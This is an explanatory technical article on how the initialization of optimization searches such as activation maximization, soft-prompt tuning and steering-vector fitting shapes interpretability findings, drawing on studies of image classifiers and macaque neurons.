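# How the Starting Point of a Search Affects Explanations of AI Models

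## How a search produces an explanation, and where the starting point enters

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained AI models, such as which patterns in an image or text activate a given part of a model and how that part affects the output. Many of its methods run a search, in which a program changes an image, prompt, vector or other object a little at a time to raise a score. When the score stops rising, researchers interpret the result as a fact about the model. The object the search begins with is called its starting point, or initialization, and changing it can change the result.

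Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, studied CaffeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The network has one output unit per category, an artificial neuron whose activation (the number it outputs) rises as a photograph looks more like a member of that category. The researchers had a program create images that raise the activation of the bell pepper unit. One run produced a single red pepper on a white background. Another run, which differed only in its starting image, produced green peppers on the plant. The unit might respond to red peppers, to peppers of any colour, or just to the shiny skin that both pictures share. Someone who had seen only the first picture could easily have concluded that the unit responds to red peppers.

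Nguyen and colleagues chose these starts on purpose. They sorted about 1,300 training photographs of peppers into ten clusters, averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, and began one run from each blurry average. An average of red peppers is already reddish, so the pepper pictures raise the question of how much of each picture was there before the search began, as well as whether the unit has several kinds of response.

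### Activation maximization

The technique behind the pepper pictures is activation maximization. Write x for an image and a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives that image. The aim is to find

x* = arg max [a(x) − R(x)],

that is, the image for which the activation minus a penalty R(x) is largest. The penalty is there because activation alone is a poor guide. Without it the search tends to end in what Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, call rubbish examples: fine-grained noise that no person would recognise, but that CaffeNet still classifies as a bell pepper. A common choice for R(x) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes speckle expensive and smooth areas cheap.

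Nobody can try every image. CaffeNet takes images 227 pixels wide and 227 high, with three colour values per pixel, so x is a list of more than 150,000 numbers. Researchers therefore use gradient ascent, which works as follows. The program fills the image with starting values, usually random noise, and runs the network to get the activation. It then works backwards through the network to compute, for every colour value, how much the activation would change if that value rose slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. The program moves every value a small distance in the direction that raises the activation, corrects for the penalty, and repeats the whole procedure on the new image:

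x(t+1) = x(t) + ε₁ · ∂a/∂x − ε₂ · ∂R/∂x.

The small numbers ε₁ and ε₂ set the step sizes. The search changes only the image and keeps the network's weights fixed. It stops when the activation passes a threshold or after a fixed number of steps. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses 1,000 steps throughout, while *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses 2,560.

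Most of the trouble with starting points arises because each step depends only on the slope at the current image. The program never compares its result with distant images that might score higher, or with different images that score just as well.

### Other objects of search

Images are the oldest case, and the search for one usually starts from random noise. The noise can be random pixels, but Zhu and Cangelosi describe an image as a sum of waves and start with random wave strengths, which gives smoother results.

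Language models allow a similar search. A language model first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector called its embedding. A soft prompt is a sequence of learned vectors that researchers feed to the model in place of word embeddings. Gradient methods can adjust these vectors freely because they need not match any real word. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) compares three starting points: random numbers, the embeddings of words sampled from the vocabulary, and the embeddings of the answers that the model should choose between. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the second, starting each 256-vector prompt from the embeddings of sampled words.

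Researchers add a steering vector to a model's internal activations while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour. The simplest way to compute one is to subtract the average activations in one condition from the average in another, which involves no search and so no starting point. The alternative is to fit the vector step by step. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods for image and video generators. When the researchers train vectors directly on a reward, they start from zero, a natural choice because adding a zero vector leaves the model unchanged.

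A text prompt search looks for a string of actual tokens that produces a chosen output or activation. There is nothing halfway between two tokens, so the program cannot adjust the string gradually. Instead, it tries substitutions and keeps the ones that improve the score. The search commonly starts from a row of placeholder tokens, such as exclamation marks, or from a phrase that a person wrote. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) gives a harmless example, a search for a suffix that makes a model reply in German. Its search method involves random choices, so two runs can diverge even when they start from the same text.

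Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) differ from the other methods because the search produces a whole vocabulary for describing the model instead of a single input. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its training is a search over all the weights that define the dictionary, and it normally begins from random weights. Researchers may then use the trained SAE in a further search. *SALVE* (2025) starts from a noise image and looks for the picture that most activates one SAE feature. That picture depends on both the starting image and the SAE's initial weights.

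### Separate peaks

A score can have more than one peak, and gradient ascent climbs whichever one it happens to be near. A function of a single number is enough to show this:

f(x) = 0.2x − (x² − 1)².

The squared term creates two peaks of equal height, at x = 1 and x = −1, and the term 0.2x raises the right peak and lowers the left one. The higher peak is then near x = 1.02, with a value of about 0.20, and the lower one is near x = −0.97, with a value of about −0.20. The slope at any point is 0.2 − 4x(x² − 1). If each step moves x by one tenth of the slope, a run that starts at 0.5 goes to 0.67, 0.84 and 0.96 and settles at 1.02. A run that starts at −0.5 goes to −0.63, −0.76 and −0.87 and settles at −0.97. Every small change from there lowers the score, so the run ends, although a better answer exists about two units away.

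Such a result, which no small change can improve, is called a local maximum. Its basin is the set of starting points from which a given search reaches it. Here the border between the basins is at about −0.05, the bottom of the valley between the peaks. If the steps are small enough, every start below that border leads to the lower peak, so someone who drew starts evenly between −2 and 2 would get the worse answer almost half the time. How often a result turns up depends on the width of its basin, so the most frequent result is not necessarily the one with the highest peak.

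The definition refers to "a given search" because the peak a run reaches depends on how the search takes its steps, as well as on where it starts. With the step size above, a run from −2, where the slope is 24.2, jumps to 0.42 in one step and goes on to the higher peak. With steps a tenth as long, a run from the same start on the same function reaches the lower peak. Olah and colleagues similarly note that, for real images, rescaling the space in which the program takes its steps leaves the peaks where they are but can stretch or shrink their basins, and so change which one a run falls into.

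A supplement to Nguyen and colleagues' 2016 work gives decent evidence that image classifiers have separate peaks like these. The researchers took two photographs of the same category from different clusters, blended them in eight intermediate proportions, and started a run from each blend. Most runs ended in one type of picture or the other. The ostrich runs, for instance, ended either with large heads against a blue sky or with distant birds on a grassy plain. If the score had one broad peak, every run should have ended in much the same picture, and if the start simply carried through, the results should have been blends. Peppers were an exception, as runs from a stuffed or cut-open pepper ended with a whole one. The researchers suggest that whole peppers may be much more common in the training data and have a larger basin, or that the network may never have learned to connect the stuffing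 with the category. The experiment does not decide between these explanations.

### Directions that the score ignores

Results can also differ when there is only one best score. Take a function of two numbers,

f(x, y) = −(x − 1)².

Gradient ascent follows the slope in x and moves x towards 1. It never moves y, because y does not appear in the formula and so the slope in y is zero everywhere. A run from (0, 3) ends at (1, 3) and a run from (0, −7) ends at (1, −7). Both reach the maximum score of 0. The final y is just the random starting value, so a researcher who read meaning into it would be mistaken. A direction along which the score does not change, like y here, is called a flat direction.

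With separate peaks, a researcher can compare heights and keep the better result. Here the researcher cannot use the score to choose between results, and taking more steps, or more careful ones, would not change that.

Flat directions are easy to find in practice. For example, a unit in an early layer of an image network receives input from only a small patch of the image. Pixels outside the patch have no effect on its activation, so they keep their starting values unless a penalty acts on them.

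For linear problems there is an exact formula. Suppose that the search looks for a vector v that satisfies Av = b, where A is a matrix with fewer rows than columns, so that infinitely many vectors will do. Gradient descent (the same procedure, run downhill on an error instead of uphill on a score) reduces the squared difference between Av and b with the update

v(k+1) = v(k) − α Aᵀ(Av(k) − b).

Whatever the error is, the change in v is always a combination of the rows of A. A part of v that is perpendicular to all the rows, which A multiplies to zero, can never change. Gruber and Avron (2024), in *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias*, prove where the process ends. When the rows of A are independent and the step size α is small enough, their result amounts to

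v(final) = v₀ + A⁺(b − Av₀).

Here v₀ is the starting point and A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, which converts the remaining error into the smallest change of v that removes it. The search makes only this change and leaves the rest of v₀ unchanged.

Suppose, for example, that two numbers must add up to 2. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent ends at (1, 1). Starting from (5, 1), where the sum is 4 too high, it subtracts 2 from each number and ends at (3, −1). Both answers satisfy the condition exactly. In the second run, the difference between the two numbers stays at 4 because the condition depends only on their sum. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes the part that stays unchanged as the component not "seen" by the data.

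Starting from zero leads to the smallest exact solution. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that, in the linear case, a small penalty on the size of v has nearly the same effect, bringing gradient descent close to that solution from any start. Different runs then agree, but this agreement is not a discovery about A, because it comes from the preference for small vectors that the researcher put in. Neural networks are not linear, so the formula does not apply to them exactly, but the reasoning behind it still applies to any direction in which the slope stays at zero for the whole run.

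### Unfinished runs and starts that contain the answer

The formula describes where a search ends if it runs forever, but real searches stop. Gruber and Avron's proof also shows that, after k steps, the share of the start remaining in a direction to which A responds with strength σ is (1 − ασ²)ᵏ. If ασ² is 0.01, then 1,000 steps reduce the start's share to less than one part in ten thousand. If it is 0.001, the same 1,000 steps leave 37 per cent. The second direction is not flat, and enough steps would remove the start from it, but when the run stops it looks rather like a flat one. A weak penalty also removes the start slowly. If we add −0.01y² to the two-variable function above and take steps of one tenth of the slope, a run that begins with y = 3 still has y at about 0.4 after 1,000 steps.

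When optimizing images, Olah and colleagues found that ordinary gradient descent seemed to keep improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, and concluded that it had not converged and was just moving very slowly. The evidence that searches for soft prompts stop too soon is less direct. *Distribution Prompting* (2025) adjusts prompts to make a language model give chosen probabilities to the possible next tokens, and finds that different random starts can leave significantly different errors. Flat directions cannot explain these differences, because moving along them does not change the score, but separate peaks or runs that stopped too soon could.

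The remaining possibility is that the content was already in the starting point. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues gives an extreme example. If a search starts from a photograph of a school bus and raises the activation for "ostrich", a slight change may be enough for the network to classify the picture as an ostrich, even though it still looks like a school bus. A viewer who knows the search started from a bus would not conclude that the ostrich unit responds to buses.

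Other cases are harder to judge. When Lester and colleagues started soft prompts from the names of the possible answers, those names were typically still the nearest words to the learned vectors at the end of training. This could mean that the names are useful to the model, or that nothing in the training moved the vectors closer to another word. Nguyen and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their averaged pepper photographs. An average of 15 photographs may contain a translucent copy of each one, which the search then recovers. They also report evidence against this, which they call inconclusive. The finished images often kept the average's overall colour layout but did not follow its outlines, and they contained new details, for example at a different size.

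### Two kinds of seed

Random starts come from a seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, search for images that a model of brain activity predicts will excite a given region of the cortex. They run each search five times, with the seeds 42, 1042, 2042, 3042 and 4042. A result that changes when only the seed changes is seed-dependent. The seed usually controls more than the start, since many image searches also shift or rotate the picture at random before each step. Using the same seed does not always give the same result. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes six runs with the same starting noise and settings that produced similar but different images. Such variation often arises because graphics processors add numbers in a varying order, which produces tiny rounding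 differences that later steps can magnify.

The model under study has its own seed, which set its random weights before training. Changing that seed produces a different model and changes the explanations. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 copies of one image classifier to nearly the same accuracy. They found that simple maps of the pixels that most affect the output varied between copies by more than the signal they shared. Such differences may be real, because the copies may rely on different features. But when two searches on one fixed model disagree, the difference cannot come from the model.

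Researchers interpret such disagreements in three ways. Some think a search will find a real preference from almost any starting point, so a result that appears in only one run is probably an accident of the search. Others think a unit can respond to several things, and that starting from different points helps find them. The third and most sceptical view is that the result reflects the search, including its starting point, penalty and stopping rule, more than the model.

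## The view that a real preference turns up from almost any start

If a search can reach a real preference from almost any start, agreement between runs is evidence about the unit. A unit deep in a network depends on its input through several layers of nonlinear operations, so its activation could easily have many peaks. Runs from random starts would then fall into different basins and end in different pictures. When they all end in much the same picture, the simplest explanation is that one peak has a basin covering most starts. On this view, the unit has one dominant preferred input, the kind that activates it most strongly.

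Even a few runs that agree support the argument somewhat. If the widest basin covered half of all starts, nine independent runs would all end in it only about 0.2 per cent of the time. If it covered 90 per cent, they would do so about 39 per cent of the time, so nine agreeing runs are weak evidence against a second, smaller basin. Agreement also does not show that the shared peak is the highest one, since a low peak can have a wide basin.

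### Nine random starts in 2009

The classic evidence comes from *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), the report that introduced activation maximization. The researchers studied two kinds of network, each with three layers of units that are trained one layer at a time. A deep belief network learns to model which images are likely, while each layer of a stacked denoising autoencoder learns to restore its input from a corrupted copy. The researchers trained networks of both kinds on 2.5 million images of handwritten digits (28 × 28 pixels), and others on 100,000 patches of natural images (12 × 12 pixels).

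Their search used a constraint in place of a penalty:

x* = arg max a(x) subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

Here ‖x‖ is the norm of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, and ρ is the average norm of the training images. Without such a limit, a program could raise the activation of many units just by increasing the contrast. A first-layer unit, for instance, computes a weighted sum w·x, and doubling x doubles the sum. With the norm fixed, this unit has only one best image, ρw/‖w‖, a rescaled picture of its weights.

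No such formula exists for the second and third layers, so the researchers used gradient ascent. They drew each starting pixel at random between 0 and 1, rescaled the image to norm ρ after each step, and stopped when the activation barely rose. They tried nine random starts per unit. Most led to roughly the same prominent pattern, and the runs reached similar activations. Erhan and colleagues found this surprising because a third-layer unit computes a complicated function of the image. They wrote that either they had been "consistently lucky" or the activations of such units tend to have a single peak.

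They also fed each finished pattern to the other units and found that it mostly activated the unit it came from. This matters because a pattern that activated every unit equally could recur in every run without revealing anything about any particular unit.

The report also suggests that if several maxima appear, one can average them, keep the one with the highest activation, or display them all. Averaging is risky because the result may not be close to a maximum. For the two-peaked function in the previous section, the average of the two peaks lies almost at the bottom of the valley between them, where the value is about −0.99, far below either peak. Keeping only the best result, as the researchers did for their main figures, hides any disagreement between runs. Readers can judge how far the runs agreed only if all the maxima are displayed.

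Some of the agreement in 2009 probably came from the way the search was set up. Pixels drawn between 0 and 1 average one half, so every starting image was a noisy grey field. Treated as vectors, two such images are about 41 degrees apart, whereas two noise images with an average of zero would be about 90 degrees apart. The nine starts therefore covered a fairly small region of the possible images. The fixed norm also tends to remove flat directions, because rescaling usually shrinks any pixel that the gradient doesn't change, so the starting noise there fades. But rescaling cannot merge separate peaks, so the result is still good evidence that few of these units had many peaks within reach of those starts.

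The finding may not extend to larger images. When Erhan and colleagues moved from 12 by 12 pixel patches to 20 by 20, the search no longer converged on a single optimum. They suggested that the method had worked because digits and tiny patches are simple, and doubted that a simple description of a unit would exist for larger images. Even the digit results raised some doubt. When they switched on one unit of a deep belief network and had the network generate matching images, the images for each unit seemed to form one or two clusters.

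### Searches through an image generator

Ten years later, *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) tested starting points on networks trained on ordinary photographs. Xiao and Kreiman designed their method, XDream, for living brains, where gradients can't be computed, but evaluated it on CaffeNet and other artificial networks.

XDream searches through an image generator, a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers (an image code) into a picture. The program starts with 20 random codes, turns them into pictures, and records how strongly each picture activates the unit. It then breeds 20 new codes, each from two parents. It favours parents with high activations, takes half of the numbers from each, and adds random changes to half of the result. Over 500 generations, it tests 10,000 pictures. For CaffeNet's goldfish unit, the final picture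 produced an activation of 72, while the best of 1.4 million photographs produced 41.

When Xiao and Kreiman repeated the XDream search from ten random sets of codes, the standard deviation of the final activation was below 10 per cent of its value. The pictures differed pixel by pixel but kept the same colours and shapes. They also tested the search on problems with a known answer by scoring each picture on its closeness to a chosen image. In most cases the search came close to that image, so XDream can find a single peak where one exists.

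Starting from photographs was a harder test. For each unit, the researchers ranked the 1.4 million photographs by activation and began runs from the 20 best, 20 from the middle and the 20 worst. They used two methods to convert photographs into codes. One adjusted a code until the generator's picture matched the photograph. The other used the photograph's activations in CaffeNet's layer fc6, which the generator had been trained to turn back into images. The table gives results from *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020), the later version of the paper. Each number is the average gain in final activation from moving up one group, from worst to middle or from middle to best. A gain of 1 would equal the activation that the best photograph produces.

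| CaffeNet layer | Codes matched to the photograph | Codes taken from fc6 |
|---|---|---|
| conv2 (early) | 0.010 | 0.044 |
| conv4 | 0.037 | 0.113 |
| fc6 | 0.047 | 0.241 |
| fc8 (output) | 0.056 | 0.353 |

In conv2, the choice of photographs made no significant difference. Xiao and Kreiman call the improvement in the higher layers slight, which fits the first column better than the second. In the output layer, two steps of 0.353 add up to a gap between runs from the best and worst photographs of about 0.7 times the best photograph's own activation. Runs from middling and bad photographs did about as well as runs from random codes. Ten random starts can therefore lead to nearly the same activation even when the unit can reach a much higher one.

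The researchers' explanation is that units in later layers are more selective, so a search limited to 10,000 pictures ends further from the best one. Runs that started from bad photographs improved on them at least as much as the other runs improved on theirs, which suggests that they had not got stuck on low peaks. If so, longer runs might converge on similar results.

Equal activation is also weak evidence that two pictures show the same thing. Xiao and Kreiman took pairs of finished pictures for the same unit, made from different random starts, and generated the pictures whose codes lay between them. In layers fc6 and fc8, the picture halfway along activated the unit less than either end did, although the in-between pictures still activated it more than most photographs did. The two finished pictures may sit on separate peaks of activation, or on a curved ridge of equally good pictures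 that the straight line between them cuts across. Either way, presenting one of them as the unit's only preferred input would be misleading.

### Repeated runs on neurons in the macaque brain

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used the same kind of search on living neurons in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*. They showed the pictures to macaque monkeys, recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and used the firing rate as the score. The pictures became more effective in nearly every run, and the firing rate changed significantly in 45 of 46 experiments on six animals.

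For one neuron, the researchers show three runs from different days. Each produced a brown object on a plain background, with a smaller pink or brown round region on top that had several dark spots. Among 2,550 natural images, this neuron responded best to the torsos and faces of monkeys, so the evolved object may well be a crude monkey. Results were less consistent at other sites. For one that responded to various body parts, one run produced something like a whole body and another produced a larger part of a body.

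These runs are better evidence about repeatability than about starting points, because every experiment began from 40 grey textures. The differences between runs could come from the search's random choices or from variation in the neuron's responses. Still, the brown and pink that the runs agreed on cannot have come from the grey starting textures.

Similarity to the evolved pictures also predicted how strongly neurons responded to new photographs. Ponce and colleagues used an artificial network to pick photographs that were similar to an evolved picture, moderately similar or very different, and showed them to the same neurons in three animals. The similar photographs produced the strongest responses and the very different ones the weakest. This is stronger evidence than a motif that recurs across runs, because a picture full of accidents of the search would predict responses to new photographs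 poorly.

### Agreement that comes from the generator

Searches from different starting points can produce similar pictures simply because they use the same image generator. Some of the pictures that Ponce and colleagues obtained contained a patch with a stereotyped shape, to the right of the centre. It appeared in the same place in a variety of runs, including simulated ones without a monkey, and the researchers traced it to a known fault of such generators. They could disregard the patch because it was easy to recognise, but a general tendency to draw rounded objects, for example, would be much harder to spot.

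Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two searches side by side on the same neurons, each with a different image generator. DeePSim, which the earlier experiments had used, makes texture-like pictures without whole objects. BigGAN makes realistic pictures of objects. In one pair of runs, BigGAN began with something like an alpaca and ended with a bird on grass, while DeePSim ended with a brown curved surface. The recording site responded about equally to both final pictures. The two pictures shared a curved edge, which formed the bird's neck in the BigGAN picture, but someone who had used only BigGAN might have reported a preference for birds.

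Across 154 paired sessions, the final pictures for the same site were only slightly more alike than those for different sites. On a similarity measure computed by an artificial network, matching pairs averaged 0.414 and mismatched pairs 0.397, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Wang and Ponce also mapped which parts of each picture best predicted the firing rate. The two maps for one site had a median correlation of 0.13, against 0.004 for maps from different sites. They conclude that the neurons respond to local features that can occur in very different scenes. That seems right, but the small differences between matching and mismatched pairs suggest that much of what a viewer notices in such a picture comes from the generator.

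In some brain areas, the search's success depended on the generator. In the primary visual cortex, where cortical processing of images begins, all ten DeePSim runs raised the firing rate significantly and none of the ten BigGAN runs did. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, the generators did about equally well, with 67 and 65 successes in 106 sessions. Even there, although average firing rates were equal, the DeePSim pictures produced the stronger response between 50 and 90 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and the BigGAN pictures did so from about 110 milliseconds.

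### Larger networks without a generator

Searches that adjust the image directly avoid this problem, but reports about them conflict. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that people cherry-pick the resulting images, which are "heavily dependent on the initial image". Nguyen and colleagues found that runs starting from a single photograph sometimes ended with the same type of picture as the photograph and sometimes with a different type.

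An experiment in *Towards interpreting computer vision based on transformation invariant optimization* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) suggests how both sides could be right. The researchers searched for images that ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, would label as a soccer ball, rotating the image between rounds of search. They started from plain fields of colour ranging from black through grey to white. Every start produced the hexagonal edges of a soccer ball, but the finished images clearly differed, and the researchers judged by eye that a dark grey start worked best. Changing the start would therefore undermine a claim about the whole picture, but not a claim that the unit responds to hexagonal edges.

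Bladon and Bent obtained a similar result in 2026 with a much newer model. Their system combines V-JEPA 2, a 40-layer video network, with TRIBE v2, which uses V-JEPA 2's output to predict brain activity. They did not use an image generator, because any face in the result might then have come from the generator's training on faces. For each of seven brain regions, the general type of image stayed the same across five seeds while the arrangement varied. Every image for a region that responds to faces contained facial features, and every image for a region that responds to motion contained streaks. As *Human-aligned Deep Learning* showed, some variation would occur even from identical starts.

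The face result is a little weaker than it looks, because Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five face images in their main figure with the clearest face their method had produced. They also report that the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, which is a problem for anyone who keeps only the highest-scoring run. Each target was an average over dozens or hundreds of points on the cortex, so the experiment does not show whether single units in current networks have one dominant peak.

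Close agreement did not make the images easier to interpret, either. The five runs agreed most closely for a region that responds to scenes, all producing mostly straight, parallel lines. Bladon and Bent felt least able to interpret this region, since the lines do not obviously look like places. For V3, an earlier visual region, the highest-scoring image had a higher predicted activation in the neighbouring region V4 (0.251) than in V3 itself (0.179). Finding this required comparing regions, much as Erhan and colleagues compared units, rather than repeating the V3 search.

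Agreement between starts can even be engineered. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) describes a network altered so that searches for all the units in a layer return nearly identical, misleading pictures, whether they start from random noise or a natural photograph. Those pictures would pass a test of agreement between starts, but they should fail a test like the one Ponce and colleagues ran, where a search result has to predict responses to new photographs.

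## The view that different starts reveal different responses

Many units respond strongly to more than one kind of input, and a search that returns the same picture every time can show only one of these kinds. On this view, researchers should vary the starting point on purpose, because each new start may reveal a response that earlier runs missed. Agreement between runs may only mean that the researchers tried too narrow a range of starting points.

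The premise that one unit can respond to very different things is hard to dispute for output units. The photographs from which CaffeNet learned the category "grocery store" include rows of fruit and shopfronts seen from the car park, which share few shapes or colours. A unit that responded to only one of these would fail to recognise the other. Units in the middle of a network have no category to match, but they too can respond to unrelated things. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a neuron that responds strongly to both donuts and carrots, and another that responds to people in some images and to a bracket in others. These observations come from showing the model ordinary images, so they do not depend on where any search began.

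With a unit like this, a search from random noise may show only one response, or it may mix several. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that when the start favours no particular kind of pepper, different areas of the image develop towards different kinds. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) likewise notes that optimized images often show a mix of unrelated objects and textures. Such a mixture is hard to interpret, because someone looking at a picture of a donut and a carrot could not tell whether the unit needs both or whether either would be enough.

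### Starting from groups of photographs

Nguyen and colleagues designed multifaceted feature visualization, the method behind the pepper pictures, to make a separate picture for each kind of response, which they call a facet. As with the peppers, there are ten runs, each starting from the average of the 15 photographs nearest the centre of a different cluster. For the grocery store unit, the program finds the clusters in four steps.

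1. The program shows CaffeNet the roughly 1,300 training photographs of grocery stores. For each one, it records the activations of the 4,096 units in fc7, the last layer before the output.
2. It compresses each list of 4,096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of numbers that vary most between photographs.
3. It reduces the 50 numbers to 2 with t-SNE, a method that places photographs with similar lists near each other on a flat map.
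4. It divides the map into ten clusters with k-means, which assigns each photograph to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the middle of its photographs, and repeats.

All ten runs raise the same activation under the same penalties, and the score does not reward a run for reaching a different result from the others. The researchers tried 1, 15, 50, 100 and 200 photographs and chose 15. They set the number of clusters by hand and call finding the true number of facets an open question.

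For the "grocery store" unit, the runs generated rows of differently coloured produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front. For the "movie theater" unit, they generated rows of seats facing a stage and the outside of the building by day and by night. Someone who saw only one picture for a unit would have a much poorer idea of what activates it.

The researchers also applied the method to units in the middle of the network, which have no category of their own. They clustered the 1,000 images or image patches, out of 50,000, that activated the unit most, instead of training photographs from one category. In the first two layers, the ten pictures hardly differed. From the third layer on, they differed more and more, at first in rotation and colour and later in the objects they showed. Similarly, in Xiao and Kreiman's results in the previous section, the choice of starting photographs mattered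 little in an early layer and much more near the output. But Nguyen and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so the pictures show that units with several facets exist but not how common they are.

### Whether the facet was already in the start

As with the pepper pictures, a run that starts from blurred photographs of produce may end with an image of produce because the unit responds to it, or because it was already in the starting photographs.

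One of the paper's observations is hard to interpret. CaffeNet classified one of the finished grocery store pictures as "custard apple" and another as "fig", with "grocery store" second. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works. Many of the training photographs labelled "grocery store" show little except rows of apples or artichokes, so a network trained on them should give high scores to both the shop and the fruit. If so, the unit does have a produce facet, and the picture represents it accurately.

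A sceptic could argue that the fruit label is left over from the starting average. The search was supposed to raise the activation of the grocery store unit, but it ended with a picture that the network scored higher as a fig. The network may already have classified the starting average as fruit, and the penalties may have kept the search from moving far enough away to change that. It would help to know how CaffeNet classified the blurred averages before the search, because a fruit label at that stage would make this explanation more plausible.

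A better control would start the grocery store search from something unrelated, such as an average of dog photographs. If rows of produce appeared anyway, they could not have come from the starting image. If only shopfronts appeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because produce could still be a real peak in the unit's activation that the search reaches only from nearby starts. A useful next test would then be to start the search for a different unit, such as the ostrich unit, from the average of produce photographs. If fruit remained in the picture even when the ostrich activation was high, the fruit in the grocery store pictures would be poor evidence that the grocery store unit responds to produce.

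The paper's supplement reports some runs of this kind, but not for the grocery store unit. One cluster of the images that most activated the ostrich unit consisted mostly of wild dogs, cows and giraffes. A run that started from the average of that cluster still ended with ostriches. The search can therefore replace the subject of its starting image, at least when that image is a blurry average.

A run for the "fishing reel" unit better supports the case for varied starts. It began from a photograph that contained a fish, and the search added more fish instead of reels. Because the search tends to add only what raises the activation, the unit probably does respond to fish, perhaps because people who photograph their reels often include the catch. The start seems to have led the search to a real response that a run from noise might have missed.

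Varied starts did worst on some of the units that appear to respond to the widest range of things. One unit in layer fc6, two layers before the output, responded strongly to photographs of turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. The search ended with something like a turtle wearing goggles whichever of these it started from. For another fc6 unit, runs that began from a photocopier and from a truck both ended with the same yellow dog. These results do not explain why a unit responds to trucks, although they clearly did not come from the starting images. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the turtle unit may respond to a rounded outline that most of the photographs share, or may combine several concepts. They tried two methods of tracing which pixels caused the response, but neither settled the question.

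### Rewarding pictures for being different

If some units have responses that varied starts do not reach, another option is to put the demand for variety into the score. Olah and colleagues take this approach in *Feature Visualization*, after judging that varied starts had had "limited success". They optimize several images at once and add a diversity term that falls as the images become more alike. To compare two images, they first compute a table G for each one, called a Gram matrix. Its entry for channels i and j is

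G(i, j) = Σ (activation of channel i) × (activation of channel j),

summed over all positions in the image. The table records which patterns occur together but not where they occur, so it describes the style of an image more than its layout. The diversity term is

C = − Σ cos(G_a, G_b),

summed over all pairs of different images a and b, where cos is the cosine similarity of the two tables written out as vectors. It equals 1 for tables that are identical up to scale, so the search gains by making them differ.

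For one unit, an ordinary search produced a picture with eyes and downward curves, and a viewer might have concluded that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. The researchers then checked this against photographs that activate the unit, one of which showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Without such a check, an extra picture is hard to interpret as a real response, because a search that must produce different pictures may vary them in irrelevant ways. *Feature Visualization* notes that the diversity term can introduce unrelated details such as eyes. For a unit that responds to balls, the term produced several types of ball but did not cleanly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls.

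Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, go further and argue that varied starts underestimate the diversity of even fairly simple units. Their example comes from the visual cortex. A simple cell responds to stripes of a certain width and angle in one exact position. A complex cell responds to the same stripes wherever they lie. In an idealised model, a complex cell adds the squares of two filters whose preferred positions are a quarter of a cycle apart. If φ is the position of the stripes within a cycle, its activation is

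a(φ) = cos²φ + sin²φ = 1

for every φ. The position is a flat direction, so runs from random starts end with stripes in random positions, and a researcher who compares them will see that the position doesn't matter.

A more realistic complex cell responds slightly unevenly across positions. In the version that Cadena and colleagues simulated, the activation stays above 80 per cent of its maximum at every position but peaks at one. This gives the score a gentle slope towards that position, and a search with enough steps will follow it. Four of six runs from random noise ended with the single best pattern. Someone who saw these runs could easily conclude that the cell needs stripes in one place, as a simple cell does, although it responds almost as strongly to stripes everywhere else.

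This is a serious problem for the argument from agreement. Erhan and colleagues used nine random starts, which mostly led to the same pattern. That agreement may show only that each unit's activation has one highest point. It does not show how quickly activation falls away from that point, and a unit with a long, nearly level ridge responds to many different images.

To map such ridges, Cadena and colleagues start a batch of n images from white noise and maximize

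L = Σ a(x_i) + α Σ log P(x_i) + λ min d(x_i, x_j).

The first term is the total activation. In the second, P(x) is the probability of the image under a separate model of natural images. In the third, d measures how differently two images activate the layer below the unit, and the minimum is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch. Rewarding the average distance would not ensure that all the images differ. For example, six stripe patterns split into two groups of three at opposite positions have an average pairwise angle of 108 degrees, the same as six evenly spaced patterns, but they include only two different pictures. The smallest angle is 0 degrees for the grouped patterns and 60 degrees for the evenly spaced ones.

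The number λ sets how much weight the differences between pictures get relative to activation. The researchers tried values from 0.02 to 20.48, doubling each time. For each unit of a trained network, they kept the largest value at which the average activation stayed above 90 per cent of the maximum, a threshold they chose by eye. This partly addresses the worry about irrelevant differences, because the pictures in the batch must still activate the unit strongly on average.

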